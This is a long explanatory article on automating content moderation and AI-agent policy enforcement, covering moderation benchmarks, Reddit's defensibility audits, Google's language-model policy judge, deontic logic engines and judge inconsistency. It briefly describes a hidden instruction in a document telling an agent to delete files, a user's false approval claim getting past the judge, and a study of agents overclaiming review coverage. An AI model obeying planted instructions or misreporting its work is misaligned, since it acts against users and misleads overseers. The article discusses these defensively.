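GPT-5.2 High reached 57.7 per cent when it was also given the surrounding discussion. A version of Jev has the highest total in the table, but it clears nearly everything and identifies only about a quarter of the violations, so the total alone is a poor guide to which system a moderator would want.

Never moderating would be a much harder baseline to beat on a real platform. If 5 per cent of comments broke a rule, it would be right 95 per cent of the time. At the rates in the table, GPT-5.2 High would be right 68 per cent of the time and would flag nearly a third of compliant comments. The model could help pick out comments for review, but it couldn't safely remove them by itself.

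Past cases helped Jev more on HateModerate, which tests 3,302 sentences against 41 Facebook policies on hate speech. Jev gave the exact answer for 29.4 per cent of sentences when given only the written policies, and for 51.6 per cent when also given five similar past cases. Laya, given only the policies, found every violation by flagging nearly every sentence, but it named the right policy for only about one violation in ten.

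Engineers could use Jev's confidence to help decide what to escalate, but they would have to correct it first. On the PluRule test with rules and past cases, Jev was at least 80 per cent confident in 41 per cent of its answers, and only 67.6 per cent of those were right. On a set of Bluesky posts with labelled past cases, where it only had to tell safe from unsafe, Jev was at least 80 per cent confident in 71.9 per cent of its answers, and 94.3 per cent of those were right.

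### When agreement with moderators misleads

The benchmarks so far accept one answer per question as correct. O'Herlihy and Català (2026), in *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, argue that this is a mistake when a policy allows more than one decision. Both work at Reddit, where each community adds its own rules to the platform's. A vague rule may support both removing and approving a comment. A moderator picks one, perhaps because of an unwritten custom, and a model that picks the other counts as wrong. Measuring agreement therefore lumps together real errors by the model, differences between moderators and ambiguity in the rules, although each needs a different remedy.

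Their alternative is to ask whether the rules support the decision. A second language model, the auditor, receives the content, the rules, earlier cases and a proposed decision to remove or approve. It has to cite a rule, say whether the rules could also support the opposite decision, and then assign one of three levels:

- **Robustly defensible**: a rule clearly authorises the decision.
- **Plausibly defensible**: the rules are ambiguous but could reasonably support it.
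- **Indefensible**: no rule authorises it, or the reasoning relies on something that isn't in the rules.

The defensibility index is the share of decisions at the first two levels. The ambiguity index is the share for which the auditor also finds support for the opposite decision. In default logic terms, a decision is defensible if some extension supports it, and the case is ambiguous if another extension supports the opposite.

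O'Herlihy and Català applied the audit to past Reddit decisions:

| Sample | Decisions | F1 against moderators | Defensibility index | Ambiguity index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 26,902 | 45.7% | 92.3% | 18.3% |
| With more contested cases | 19,899 | 54.3% | 87.3% | 24.9% |

In both samples, the auditor found that about 80 per cent of the model's supposed misses, posts that it had approved but a moderator had removed, were defensible. In about 6 per cent of cases, the model and the moderator agreed on a decision that the rules did not support.

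The paper attributes the difference between the two scores, 33 to 47 points, to measuring agreement. This overstates the effect, because F1 ignores approvals on which everyone agrees and the defensibility index counts them. In the second sample, the model and the moderators disagreed on 6,760 decisions, so they agreed on 66 per cent. The gap between 66 and 87.3 per cent is 21 points, which is still large.

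A defensible decision can still be wrong for a community. If a support group's moderators always remove a certain kind of joke, that custom matters even though it is unwritten. The index also favors lenient models, because an approval needs only the absence of a violation and is therefore easier to defend than a removal, which needs a rule. It is best used to test whether a decision is legitimate under the written rules, alongside a measure of what moderators actually want.

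In a survey, 121 people rated 30 cases, and their ratings correlated with the auditor's at 0.66, which is moderate support from a small set of cases. The auditor also judged 100 contested cases 1,000 times each, and in 44 of them it gave the less common of its two verdicts, defensible or indefensible, more than a tenth of the time. Single audits of hard cases are therefore unreliable, though averages over many decisions were stable. The auditor was also poor at catching decisions that cite a real rule but stretch its meaning.

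### Automating only where the rules are clear

O'Herlihy and Català use the two indices to decide which moderation decisions software may make alone. Their "governance gate" automates a community's decisions only if an audit of at least 25 decisions finds at least 90 per cent defensible and at most 15 per cent ambiguous. Human reviewers handle all decisions from the other communities. In a simulation on past decisions, the gate approved 78.6 per cent of them for automation. Reddit has not used it on live posts.

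The paper reports a 64.9 per cent reduction in risk, but the indefensible share falls by only 52 per cent, from 5.66 per cent of all decisions to 2.72 per cent of the automated ones. The larger figure appears to be based on the number of indefensible automated decisions instead of their share. Out of every 100 decisions, the model would make 5.66 indefensible ones without the gate. With the gate, it would decide 78.6 cases and make about 2.1 indefensible decisions, a fall of 62 per cent. A starting rate of about 6.1 per cent, instead of 5.66, would give the reported 64.9 per cent.

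Part of that larger reduction comes from automating fewer decisions. A gate that automated the same share of decisions but chose communities at random would cut indefensible automated decisions by 21 per cent, without making the remaining ones any better. So 52 per cent is the fairer measure of how well the gate selects communities. Even that figure may be too high, because the thresholds were chosen using the same decisions it was calculated from.

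The first test is least reliable for small communities. A community with 25 audited decisions passes if at most two are indefensible. If its true rate of indefensible decisions were 15 per cent, well over the limit, it would still pass about one time in four. A platform could reduce this risk by requiring more decisions before it automates a community, or by continuing to audit the community afterwards.

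The ambiguity limit decided more cases than the defensibility limit. Raising the required defensibility from 85 to 90 per cent excluded no further communities. If a community fails only because its rules are ambiguous, clearer rules may fix the underlying problem, which sending every decision to a reviewer does not. The auditor judged 37,286 decisions from the community r/AskReddit three times, each time with a more detailed version of the same rules. With only the rules' titles, 18.2 per cent of the decisions were ambiguous, which is too many to pass the gate. Adding short descriptions and examples reduced this to 8.8 per cent, and the full text with exceptions reduced it to 7.4 per cent.

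## Applying rules with a logic engine, a language model or both

In the moderation benchmarks, language models read a policy and judged posts directly. AgenticRei does the opposite, keeping the language model out of the decision and applying formal rules. Other systems combine the two. Suppose a shop's AI agent may not refund more than 75 dollars unless a manager has approved the refund. Three designs can apply this rule:

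| Design | How it applies the refund rule | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Logic engine | An engineer writes the rule in a formal language. The engine compares the amount with 75 and looks for an approval in the shop's records. | The formal rule may not match the policy, or a record may be wrong. |
| Language model as judge | A model reads the rule in English, along with the conversation, and decides whether the refund complies. | The model may misread the rule or the facts, or reason badly from them. |
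| Hybrid | A model drafts the formal rule or extracts facts from the conversation, and an engine decides. | The draft or the extracted facts may be wrong. |

### Google's language-model judge

Google's semantic governance policies, in preview as of November 2026, use a language model as the judge. Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview* explains that administrators write rules in plain English and that the system does not translate them into a policy language. When an agent's model proposes a tool call, a gateway intercepts it and sends it to the judge with the rules, the user's request, the conversation so far and the list of available tools. The judge checks whether the call complies with the rules and matches what the user asked for. If both checks pass, it returns ALLOW. Otherwise it returns DENY, with a reason that the agent can pass on to the user.

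It is hard to compare a tool call with the user's request using formal rules. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*, describes Google's example of a finance team's agent that reads a planning document containing a hidden instruction to delete drafts from a folder. The only written policy concerns e-mailing unreleased results, but the judge still blocks the deletion because the user never asked for it. An engine could apply the rule "delete only what the user asked to delete", but something would first have to work out from the conversation what the user asked for.

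The judge does worse when the conversation is a poor source for a fact. In an example from Google Cloud's *Best practices*, an agent may not start a marketing campaign without explicit approval from a manager. The user tells the agent that a named vice president has approved the $50,000 budget, and the judge returns ALLOW because the conversation documents an approval. A user who lied about the approval would get the same verdict. A logic engine that took the fact from the conversation would make the same mistake, so the remedy is to look up approvals in a register that the user can't edit.

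Google's policies also have no equivalent of the superiority relation. Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* lists fields for the rule, the agents and tools it covers, and a denial message, but none for priority. It tells policy authors only to avoid contradictions. They can write an exception into a rule with "unless", but nested exceptions are then as hard to maintain as in the rewritten r1. Because the judge can't escalate, a missing approval leads to a denial, and the agent or user has to obtain the approval and try again.

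Pogorelec quotes Deepti Sehrawat, a Google engineer, who warns that verdicts may vary because language models are probabilistic. Sehrawat recommends starting with a "dry run", in which the judge logs its verdicts and reasons but blocks nothing. This is sensible because Google's documentation gives no error rates. In a sample log entry from Google Cloud, the judge uses 1,859 tokens (short pieces of text) to approve a refund, partly by checking the length of an order number, which one line of ordinary code could check exactly.

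### The argument for an engine

The usual argument for a logic engine has three premises:

1. The engine is deterministic, so the same rules and facts always give the same verdict.
2. The rules say what the policy means.
3. The facts are right.

If all three are true, the engine's verdicts are the ones the policy requires.

The logic engine is deterministic, so an engineer can rerun an old decision and get the same verdict. The engineer can also see which rule produced it. If that rule was wrong, correcting it also corrects every later case of the same kind. A language model's verdict can change between runs, and a clearer instruction may not have the intended effect.

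But a deterministic engine with a wrong rule gives the wrong verdict every time that rule decides a case. In a hybrid, only the engine's step is deterministic, because the model may extract different facts from the same post on different runs. So the argument depends mostly on the rules and the facts.

### Vague terms

Suppose r3 forbade a graphic news image whose caption "glorifies" violence, a word many policies use. The formal version treats "glorifies" as a condition that is either true or false. This makes clear how r3 relates to r1 and r2, but it doesn't settle whether the caption "Finally" under a photograph of a dead dictator glorifies violence.

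The policy's author can add a definition, for example that a caption glorifies violence if it praises the act or presents the attacker as someone to imitate. Someone then has to decide what counts as praise. A list of forbidden words would be exact, but it would flag a mourner who quotes the killer's slogan to condemn it, and it would miss sarcasm. A classifier score above 0.8 is also exact, but then the people who labelled the training data have largely decided what "glorifies" means.

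Google Cloud advises authors to replace words such as "expensive" and "reasonable" with specific limits. This works for "expensive", which a company can define as more than 50 dollars, but there is no comparable number for "glorification".

An engine at least treats the vague term "glorifies" as a separate condition, so a platform can measure how often its reviewers agree about it and escalate captions on which they would probably disagree. This is harder with a judge that returns only an overall verdict.

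Even a term that looks precise can have several exact meanings. In the robot experiment by Waldner and colleagues, the ban on the centre cell could apply to the cube's centre or to its whole footprint, and to its entire path or only to the places where it came to rest. Depending on the reading, the same recorded runs were lawful in 65.5, 83.3, 94.8 or 97.8 per cent of cases. Unlike the vagueness of "glorifies", rule-writers can remove this kind of ambiguity by choosing one reading and publishing it with the rule.

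### Translating text into rules

An experienced coder can formalise only four or five pages of law a day by hand, according to anecdotal figures in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested whether language models could write the rules instead, using 22 passages about complaints, taken from Australia's Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code. They compared the models' rules with 52 written by experts, and counted a full match only if the conditions and the conclusion both meant the same as the experts'.

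A version of GPT-4o with extra training on other passages from the Code did best overall. It wrote 45 rules, 36 of which fully matched an expert's rule, and missed 31 per cent of the experts' rules. Five of the nine rules without a full match had the right conclusion but the wrong conditions. Every model in the comparison correctly labelled what was obligatory, forbidden or permitted, so the models were better at identifying what the Code requires than when it requires it. This is a serious weakness in a policy with exceptions, because an exception differs from the general rule partly in its conditions.

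A single missing rule can make the others useless. One clause says that a phone company may close a complaint only if the customer consents or the company has followed certain procedures. One model wrote four permissions to close a complaint but left out the prohibition to which they are exceptions:

> complaint ⇒O ¬close

An engine that allows whatever is not forbidden would then let the company close any complaint, although each of the four permissions is correct.

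The models' instructions also ask for terms, "if, then" structures, deontic labels and the final notation, but not for a superiority relation to rank conflicting rules. One of their worked examples forbids disclosing personal information but permits it if the consumer consents. Without a ranking, when the consumer has consented, the theory proves neither the prohibition nor the permission, so a default-deny engine would still refuse the disclosure. The Code also exempts disclosures necessary to deal with a complaint before the industry's ombudsman, but the example turns this exemption into a duty to disclose.

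In some respects, the scores understate what the models can do. For one passage, the experts wrote three rules and the models typically wrote six that were more detailed, but each expert rule could match only one of a model's rules. Some models also included a duty that is in the Code but that the experts had left out, and these rules counted as errors. The models, which include GPT-4o, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, are no longer the strongest available, so newer ones may do better.

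People would still disagree about what a law means even if models improved. Horner and colleagues cite an experiment in which three experienced coders formalised the same parts of the Australian Copyright Act. Working independently, they agreed on about 3 per cent of the rules, even when rules with different wording but the same meaning counted as agreement. After they settled on a common vocabulary, they agreed on 26 to 53 per cent.

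A set of formal rules is one interpretation of a text, and if the text is a law, only a court can say whether that interpretation is right. A company can more easily settle how to interpret its own policy, because its engineers can ask the people who wrote it what they meant, and the company can adopt the formal version as the official one.

### A moderator that writes its own legal rules

In *Scalable, Context-Aware NLP Moderation for Child Safety*, Fillies, Mitsikas and colleagues use generated rules but have no expert version to compare them with. Their prototype moderates a chat room on Discord. When someone from a new country or state posts, one language model lists the relevant laws and another converts them into facts in the programming language Prolog. A third model labels each message, for example as sexual harassment. If a Prolog fact records that kind of message as illegal in the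 user's region, the system deletes it and posts a notice that names the law.

The test used 292 messages, which the system treated as if users in the European Union had sent them. The system found all the illegal messages, but only one in seven of the messages it flagged was illegal. The published scores imply these counts:

| Type of message | Number | Flagged as illegal |
|---|---|---|
| Punishable hate speech | 24 | 24 |
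| Highly toxic but lawful | 134 | 134 |
| Harmless | 134 | 10 |

The legal rules were no better at separating illegal abuse from lawful abuse than a filter that called every toxic message illegal. Fillies and colleagues defend erring on the side of caution where children are involved, and a children's chat room has good reason to delete lawful abuse too. But it should do so under its own rules, because at the rates in the test, six out of seven notices citing the law would wrongly accuse someone of breaking it.

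The format of the facts may be part of the problem. A fact can state that a category of message is illegal, alone or combined with another category, but it can't state an exception.

Fillies and colleagues report that the models wrote valid Prolog, but they don't report checking whether the cited laws support the Prolog facts. They warn that language models can invent or misinterpret law, and some of the facts in their paper illustrate the risk. One cites section 2244A of Title 18 of the US Code as the law against sexual harassment. Title 18 has a section 2244, on abusive sexual contact, but no section 2244A. Another cites section 371 for messages that combine a "dangerous conspiracy" with incitement to terrorism. Section 371 covers people who agree to commit a federal offence or defraud the United States, but "dangerous conspiracy" seems to refer to conspiracy theories.

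A logic engine applies an invented law exactly as it applies a real one, and the citation makes the notice look more trustworthy. The prototype sends each new set of rules to the server's administrator so that someone can catch a mistake. It would be safer to quarantine the new rules until a lawyer approves them.

### How errors in the facts add up

Even with perfect rules, an engine needs the right facts. If a verdict depends on three facts and a model extracts each with 95 per cent accuracy, all three are right about 86 per cent of the time (0.95³ ≈ 0.857), assuming the errors are independent. With ten facts, the figure is about 60 per cent. Without independence, the figure for three facts could be as low as 85 per cent, or as high as 95 per cent if the errors always occurred in the same cases.

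A wrong fact doesn't always lead to a wrong verdict. The image policy needs to know whether an image is graphic, whether it is news and whether its caption is celebratory. With 95 per cent accuracy on each, and with r3 > r2 and r2 > r1, a platform that allows whatever is not forbidden would get these results:

| Image | Right verdict | How often the engine returns it |
|---|---|---|
| A cat photograph | allow | 95% |
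| A graphic image that is not news | deny | 90% |
| A graphic news photograph with a sober caption | allow | 91% |
| A graphic news photograph with a celebratory caption | deny | 90% |

The engine gets about one graphic image in ten wrong, although its rules and logic are perfect. Some of its correct verdicts are also based on wrong facts. In about 5 per cent of cases, the model fails to label the sober news photograph as graphic. The engine still allows the photograph, but a rule that puts a warning screen over graphic images would not apply.

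Waldner and colleagues measured the effect of wrong facts. Their robot uses a learned model to predict where each push will leave the cube, and the engine applies its rules to the predicted position. The robot kept the cube entirely out of illegal cells in 93 per cent of runs with the true positions from the simulator, compared with 64.7 per cent with predicted ones. Wrong facts thus accounted for about 28 percentage points of the failures. The remaining 7 points occurred even with true positions, so correct rules and facts don't guarantee compliance if the planner has limits of its own.

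On average, the predicted position was 3.1 centimetres off, nearly a quarter of a cell's width. For one push in a hundred, it was off by at least 19 centimetres, more than a cell's width. These errors also created duties that should not have existed. One rule requires the robot to move the cube out of the centre cell if it ends up there. This duty arose 129 times, but in 68 of those cases the cube was actually in another cell.

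The engine recorded the rule and the facts behind each conclusion, so the researchers could find these false duties by comparing the recorded facts with the simulator. The engine was also quick, taking 16.6 milliseconds per decision, compared with 12.5 seconds of planning for each push. The robot responded to the rules. When it had a chance to push the cube into the centre cell, it did so 7.4 per cent of the time if the sign forbade it and 53.5 per cent if the sign permitted it.

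### Norms that depend on beliefs

If facts are often uncertain, the rules can take that into account. In Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, the conditions of a norm can refer to what an agent believes ("doxastic" means "about belief"). Bp means that the agent believes p, and B̂p means that it considers p possible, which is defined as not believing ¬p. A platform could then have the norm:

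> Publishing an image is forbidden if the platform considers it possible that the image shows a minor.

This norm covers an unchecked image, but not one that a reliable check has cleared. Standard defeasible logic can distinguish the two only if the check outputs "¬minor" as a fact.

The logic also allows an act to be both obligatory and forbidden without contradiction. Each norm has a weight, and the agent chooses the action with the lowest total weight of violations. Suppose a court has ordered a platform to publish a notice (weight 3), and another norm forbids publishing photographs of minors (weight 5). If the platform believes that the notice contains a photograph of a minor, it should withhold the notice, because withholding violates the norm with the lower weight. If the person is in fact an adult, the platform has disobeyed the court unnecessarily, since publishing would have violated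 neither norm.

Engesser and Ciabattoni distinguish the best choice given the agent's beliefs from the best choice given the facts. They prove that the two are the same under conditions they call locality and truthfulness. Under these conditions, a program can also efficiently convert the problem into weighted partial MaxSAT, a standard optimisation problem. Existing software can solve it, though some large cases may still take a long time.

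These results are theorems, not measurements of a working system. The system still needs accurate facts, because an agent with false beliefs can make the wrong choice. The belief operators don't carry probabilities, so an engineer has to decide how confident a classifier must be before the system treats its output as a belief.

Another drawback of adding up weights is that enough minor norms can override a serious one, which doesn't happen with the superiority relation. For example, two norms, each with a weight of 3, outweigh one with a weight of 5. A policy author who doesn't want this has to give the serious norm a weight greater than the sum of all the minor ones.

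### Correcting the rules case by case

Beliefs help with uncertain facts, but not with rules that misstate the policy. One remedy is to correct the rules as cases arise. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, propose this for AI agents in general, with an AI therapy assistant as their example. GRACE has three parts:

- The **moral module** uses explicit reasons to work out which types of action are permissible. The reasons have priorities, much like defaults in Horty's logic.
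- The **decision-making module** contains the agent itself, which picks the most effective action of a permissible type.
- The **guard** blocks any action that is not of a permissible type.

Suppose a patient tells the assistant about a plan for self-harm. Confidentiality is a reason to tell nobody, but the danger is a reason to alert someone. If the danger takes priority, the moral module rules out staying silent, and the assistant then chooses the best way to alert someone.

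If the assistant stays silent, a "moral advisor", such as a committee of experts, can object. The advisor states what the assistant should have done and why. The moral module adds that reason for use in similar cases, so nobody has to foresee every exception. However, the advisor gives feedback only when it finds a violation, so the rules don't change when it overlooks one.

GRACE also has to match particular actions to general types of action. The moral module may require the assistant to "assess the risk of self-harm", but the agent produces text, so GRACE needs a way to determine whether a given reply counts as such an assessment, which Jahn and colleagues acknowledge is difficult. The problem of vague terms therefore affects the agent's output as well as the facts that go into the rules.

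There is still little evidence for GRACE. The therapy assistant is an illustration, and the paper leaves a full empirical evaluation to future work. The paper also refers to two proof-of-concept implementations, one for reinforcement learning (training by reward) and one for language models. These suggest that the design is feasible, but they do not show how often it would prevent a harmful action.

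### Choosing a design for each condition

A policy can use different designs for different parts. In the refund rule, the amount is an argument of the tool call and the approval is an entry in a register, so an engine can check both without a language model. In the image policy, a language model has to classify the caption as celebratory or not, but the engine can still apply the ranking of r1, r2 and r3 and escalate the image if the classification is uncertain.

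A language-model judge is most useful for conditions that nobody can list in advance, such as whether a deletion matches what the user wanted. It is safest as an additional check that can block an action but can't release one that the engine has denied. If a user's false claim of a manager's approval gets past the judge, the engine still denies the action because the register contains no approval. The judge's mistakes can also block more legitimate actions, so a company should measure them in a dry run before it enforces the verdicts.

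## Conflicts, gaps and consistent treatment of similar cases

Whether an engine, a language model or both apply a policy, its author usually wants the verdicts to be consistent. That can mean four things:

| Demand | Example of a failure | Does defeasible logic prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| No contradictory conclusions | The theory proves that a post is both forbidden and permitted | Yes, if the ranking has no cycle and the facts and strict rules don't contradict one another |
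| No unresolved conflicts | r1 and r2 both apply and nobody has ranked them | No |
| No gaps | No rule covers a payment that an agent proposes | No |
| Like cases treated alike | Two near-identical posts get different verdicts | Only if the engine has the same facts and rules both times |

The logic prevents contradictions because its ranking of rules has no cycles. When rules on both sides of a question apply, at least one of them isn't outranked by any of the others, so the theory can't prove the opposite of that rule's conclusion. If the rules are unranked, the theory proves neither side and the conflict remains unresolved.

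### When one undecided question affects another

Suppose a platform has two unranked rules about what counts as news. Rule r2, which permits graphic news images and outranks the ban in r1, depends on the answer:

> a1: posted by a newspaper ⇒ news
>
> a2: labelled as opinion ⇒ ¬news

A newspaper posts a graphic photograph with an opinion column. Rules a1 and a2 conflict, so the theory proves neither "news" nor "¬news". Standard defeasible logic then treats "news" as unproven, an approach called ambiguity blocking, so rule r2 doesn't apply. Nothing else opposes r1, so the theory proves that publishing is forbidden.

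Ambiguity propagation carries the doubt forward by adding a status weaker than proof, called support. "News" has support because a1 applies and a2 is not stronger. Under propagation, a rule needs proven conditions to establish its conclusion, but only supported conditions to block an opposing rule. So r2 can't establish the permission, but it does block r1, and the theory proves neither the permission nor the prohibition.

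With blocking, the verdict is deny. With propagation, it depends on the platform's convention for undecided cases.

Governatori and Rotolo (2023), in *Deontic Ambiguities in Legal Reasoning*, argue that the law needs both methods. In their example, one piece of evidence suggests that the accused was responsible for an act, and an equally reliable piece suggests the opposite. Responsibility leads to a guilty verdict, which outranks the presumption of innocence. A person who is not guilty gets compensation for a wrongful accusation.

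| Method | Verdict | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| blocking throughout | not guilty | owed |
| propagation throughout | undecided | undecided |
| propagation only for the condition of the compensation rule | not guilty | not owed |

Blocking gives the right verdict but wrongly awards compensation, since nobody has shown that the accusation was mistaken. Under propagation, the court cannot even acquit. In *Annotated Defeasible Logic*, Governatori and Maher (2017) get the result in the last row by letting a rule's author mark how each condition must be proved. They link propagation to proof beyond reasonable doubt.

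The problem also arises for norms. In 2019 the captain of the rescue ship Sea-Watch 3 took migrants into an Italian port despite a government ban, citing a duty under the law of the sea. Suppose nobody has ranked the duty and the ban. Refusing to rescue is then weakly permitted. If forcing a ship to attempt a rescue it may refuse were a crime, an official who ordered the rescue would be a criminal only because two other norms conflict. Governatori and Rotolo therefore don't let a weak permission serve as the ground for a punishment, although a permission that some rule states explicitly still can. (In the real case, a judge held that international law prevailed.)

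A platform could similarly require stronger proof for penalties than for removals. It could keep the newspaper's photograph offline if the prohibition is provable under ambiguity blocking, but add a strike to the account only if the prohibition is also provable under ambiguity propagation.

The printed definition of propagation for obligations needs a correction before anyone implements it. It lets a rule overrule any opposing rule that isn't stronger, so two conflicting obligations with no ranking between them would overrule each other, and the theory would prove both. The overruling rule has to be the stronger one, as in standard defeasible logic.

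### Finding conflicts before deployment

An engine that only decides cases as they arrive discovers a conflict when a real post triggers it. Its author can instead search all possible cases in advance. Take r1 to r3 together with r4, which forbids images of identifiable private people, and r5, which lifts that ban if the person consents. The five conditions (graphic, news, celebratory, private person, consent) can each be true or false, which gives 32 combinations. The rules decide 20 of them. Another 8 are gaps, because the image is neither graphic nor of a private person. The remaining 4 are conflicts, all of them over graphic images of private people:

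| Image | Combinations | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| News, sober caption, no consent | 1 | r2 permits it, r4 forbids it |
| Not news, consent | 2 | r5 permits it, r1 forbids it |
| News, celebratory caption, consent | 1 | r5 permits it, r3 forbids it |

As before, r4 > r2 repairs the first row. The obvious repair for the other two rows is r1 > r5, since one person's consent doesn't make a graphic image acceptable to everyone else. Each repair works alone, but together they create the cycle r1 > r5 > r4 > r2 > r1. For a sober news photograph of a consenting person, the theory now proves both the permission and the prohibition. It proves the permission because r2 overrules r1 and r5 overrules r4, and the prohibition because r4 overrules r2 and r1 overrules r5. Defeasible logic normally excludes this contradiction, but a cycle can allow it, so the author has to check for cycles after every repair.

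Giving each prohibition its own intermediate conclusion is safer. Rules r1 to r3 then determine only whether an image breaks the graphic-content policy, and r4 and r5 determine only whether it breaks the privacy policy. Publishing is forbidden if the image breaks either policy. This settles all four conflicts without a new ranking. However, publishing an acceptable image is only weakly permitted unless the author adds a rule that permits it.

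Forty conditions would give more than a trillion combinations, too many to list. *Access-Control Policies via Belnap Logic* (Bruns and Huth, 2008) defines a language for questions about a policy and translates those questions into logical formulas. A SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true, can then find a request that falls into a gap or a conflict, or show that none exists. Solvers can usually rule out large groups of requests at once, though the worst case still takes exponential time. The search can report combinations that never occur in practice, and it can't find a conflict that depends on a condition nobody wrote down.

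### Specificity, recency and authority

The three legal principles for ranking norms help settle only some of the conflicts the author finds. Specificity, for example, can't rank r2 and r4, because neither covers a subset of the other's cases.

The principles can also disagree. Suppose a user posts a graphic photograph of a road accident in a local news group, and three norms apply:

| Set by | Year | Covers | Requires | Principle that favours it |
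|---|---|---|---|---|
| the platform | 2023 | graphic images | a warning screen | authority |
| the group | 2024 | graphic images of road accidents | publication without a screen | specificity |
| the group | 2026 | graphic images | removal | recency |

Lawyers usually give priority to the rule from the higher authority, which here leads to a warning screen. A traditional maxim holds that a later general law does not repeal an earlier special one, so it favours the group's more specific 2024 rule over its later general one. The group can avoid the question by stating which of its rules prevails. *Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences* notes that legislators can do this.

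Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024), in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, reject specificity as a separate principle and call it a "red herring". Suppose you must cook on Monday but must not cook vegetables on Monday morning. You can obey both norms by cooking something else, so there is no conflict for specificity to resolve in the ban's favour. When two norms do conflict, their calculus follows the later one. If "do not cook vegetables" comes first and "you must help cook vegetables" second, helping becomes an exception to the ban. In the reverse order, the ban cancels the duty to help.

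This contradicts the legal maxim, and which is right depends on where the norms come from. Someone who gives a new instruction has often changed their mind. But a platform may publish all the rules of a written policy on the same day, and then recency can't rank them. And if a platform reissued r1 unchanged a year after r2, recency would cancel the exception for news, which nobody would have intended. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that they model one speaker's changing norms, whereas earlier work inspired by law treated norms as an unordered set.

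### Norms that change over time

An AI agent that serves one person has to keep up with such changes. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, make an agent check a person's current norms before it carries out a plan. They prove four results, which their examples about a woman named Karli illustrate:

| Permission or duty | Prohibition | Does the order matter? | Result |
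|---|---|---|---|
| You may tell my husband my prescriptions | Do not share my medical records | yes, if the permission comes later | The agent may tell the husband the prescriptions and nothing else |
| You must share my health conditions with my children | Do not share my medical records | yes, if the prohibition comes later | The agent shares nothing |
| You may share my medical records | Do not tell my husband my prescriptions | no | The agent may share everything except the prescriptions with the husband |
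| You may share my medical records | Do not upset my husband | no | The agent may share the records only if this doesn't upset the husband |

If Karli has said nothing relevant, the agent follows a default, which its designer sets to "forbidden" for sensitive actions and "permitted" for harmless ones. A duty works only as a permission, so "You must share my health conditions" allows the agent to share them but never prompts it to.

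Olson and colleagues tested the method in a chatbot on 1,536 synthetic dialogues about sharing people's preferences, and the chatbot gave the expected answer every time. This shows that the program follows the theory, but not that the theory matches what people mean. In one dialogue, Plato says not to share his drink preferences with Socrates, then says his juice preferences may be shared. The expected answer is to refuse Socrates, although Plato could well have meant juice as an exception.

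Platforms also have to decide which version of a rule applies to an old post. Governatori and Rotolo summarise how criminal law handles this. Nobody is punished for an act that was not an offence at the time, and if the law has changed since, the version more favourable to the accused applies. A platform could follow this by removing an old post under a new rule without adding a strike. Identical posts made before and after the rule change can then rightly get different penalties, so auditors checking for equal treatment have to compare decisions made under the same version of the rules.

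### How often model judges change their verdicts

A language-model judge can change its verdict between runs even at temperature zero, where it is supposed to always choose the most probable output. Most of the recent measurements cover judges that compare or grade answers, so they are only indirect evidence about judges that apply policies.

Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts and repeated the run without changing anything. On average, 21.2 per cent of the outcomes changed between two runs, but the overall score moved by only about one point. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so the changes nearly cancelled out. A company that watched only its overall denial rate during a dry run could similarly miss individual verdicts that change when the same cases are run again.

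Other judges were more consistent. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 80 per cent of 50 comparisons. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 classified 774 incomplete reviews by whether the agent admitted the gap, did not mention it or claimed full coverage. It gave the same classification in all eight runs for 91.1 per cent of the reviews. This task is closer to moderation than the comparisons are, because the judge sorts one item into defined categories. Most of the disagreements were over whether the agent had failed to mention a gap or had claimed full coverage.

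The changes are concentrated in borderline cases. In Yorke's test, 43.4 per cent of tied comparisons changed on a rerun, compared with about 5 per cent of those with a clear winner. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the model Jev judged one set of graded answers five times. About 3 per cent of its verdicts changed at least once, and in all of those cases its average probability was within 0.1 of 0.5.

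An engineer can use disagreement between runs to choose cases for escalation. If a judge denies a certain post in 70 per cent of runs, two runs will disagree 42 per cent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). A reliable majority vote takes more runs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that it took 11 on average for a majority to match the verdict of 50 runs with 95 per cent probability. Neither method detects a judge that is consistently wrong. Yorke's judge became far more repeatable when it gave a label without reasoning, but it also declared more than twice as many ties.

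Rewording the instructions adds further variation. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, gave 25 judges 880 items under two equivalent instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" They then subtracted each judge's disagreement with itself on identical instructions:

| Task | Possible answers | Agreement lost through rewording |
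|---|---|---|
| Rate how well a summary holds together | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Decide whether a statement is correct | yes or no | 5.7 points |
| Choose the response that people preferred | A or B | 4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant passage | A or B | 3.4 points |

If judges from the same company are not counted as independent, only the first two losses clearly exceed the researchers' threshold of 2 points. A policy author should therefore prefer yes-or-no questions to ratings. Testing for repeatability alone is not enough, because Claude Haiku gave the same answer on every statement when the instruction stayed the same, but on only 95.6 per cent after the instruction was reworded.

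The wording of a policy can also affect the verdict. In a case from *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), an agent collects prices from a competitor's website without checking the terms of service. Claude Haiku judged this unsafe when the policy used "must not" and safe when it used "is prohibited from". This one pair of verdicts could reflect ordinary variation between runs. However, *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found that the judge consistently found harm more often when its instructions called it a "seasoned content safety specialist" than when they called it an expert in AI safety assessment.

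Some disagreement comes from the policy itself. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) had several models apply the rules of the social network Bluesky. The models usually chose the same label, and when two disagreed, they tended to cite different parts of the policy. When one model labelled a post rude and another labelled it safe, human annotators agreed on the better decision in only 40 per cent of cases. Rerunning a model can't settle such cases, because the rules support both readings.

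### Should escalated decisions bind later ones?

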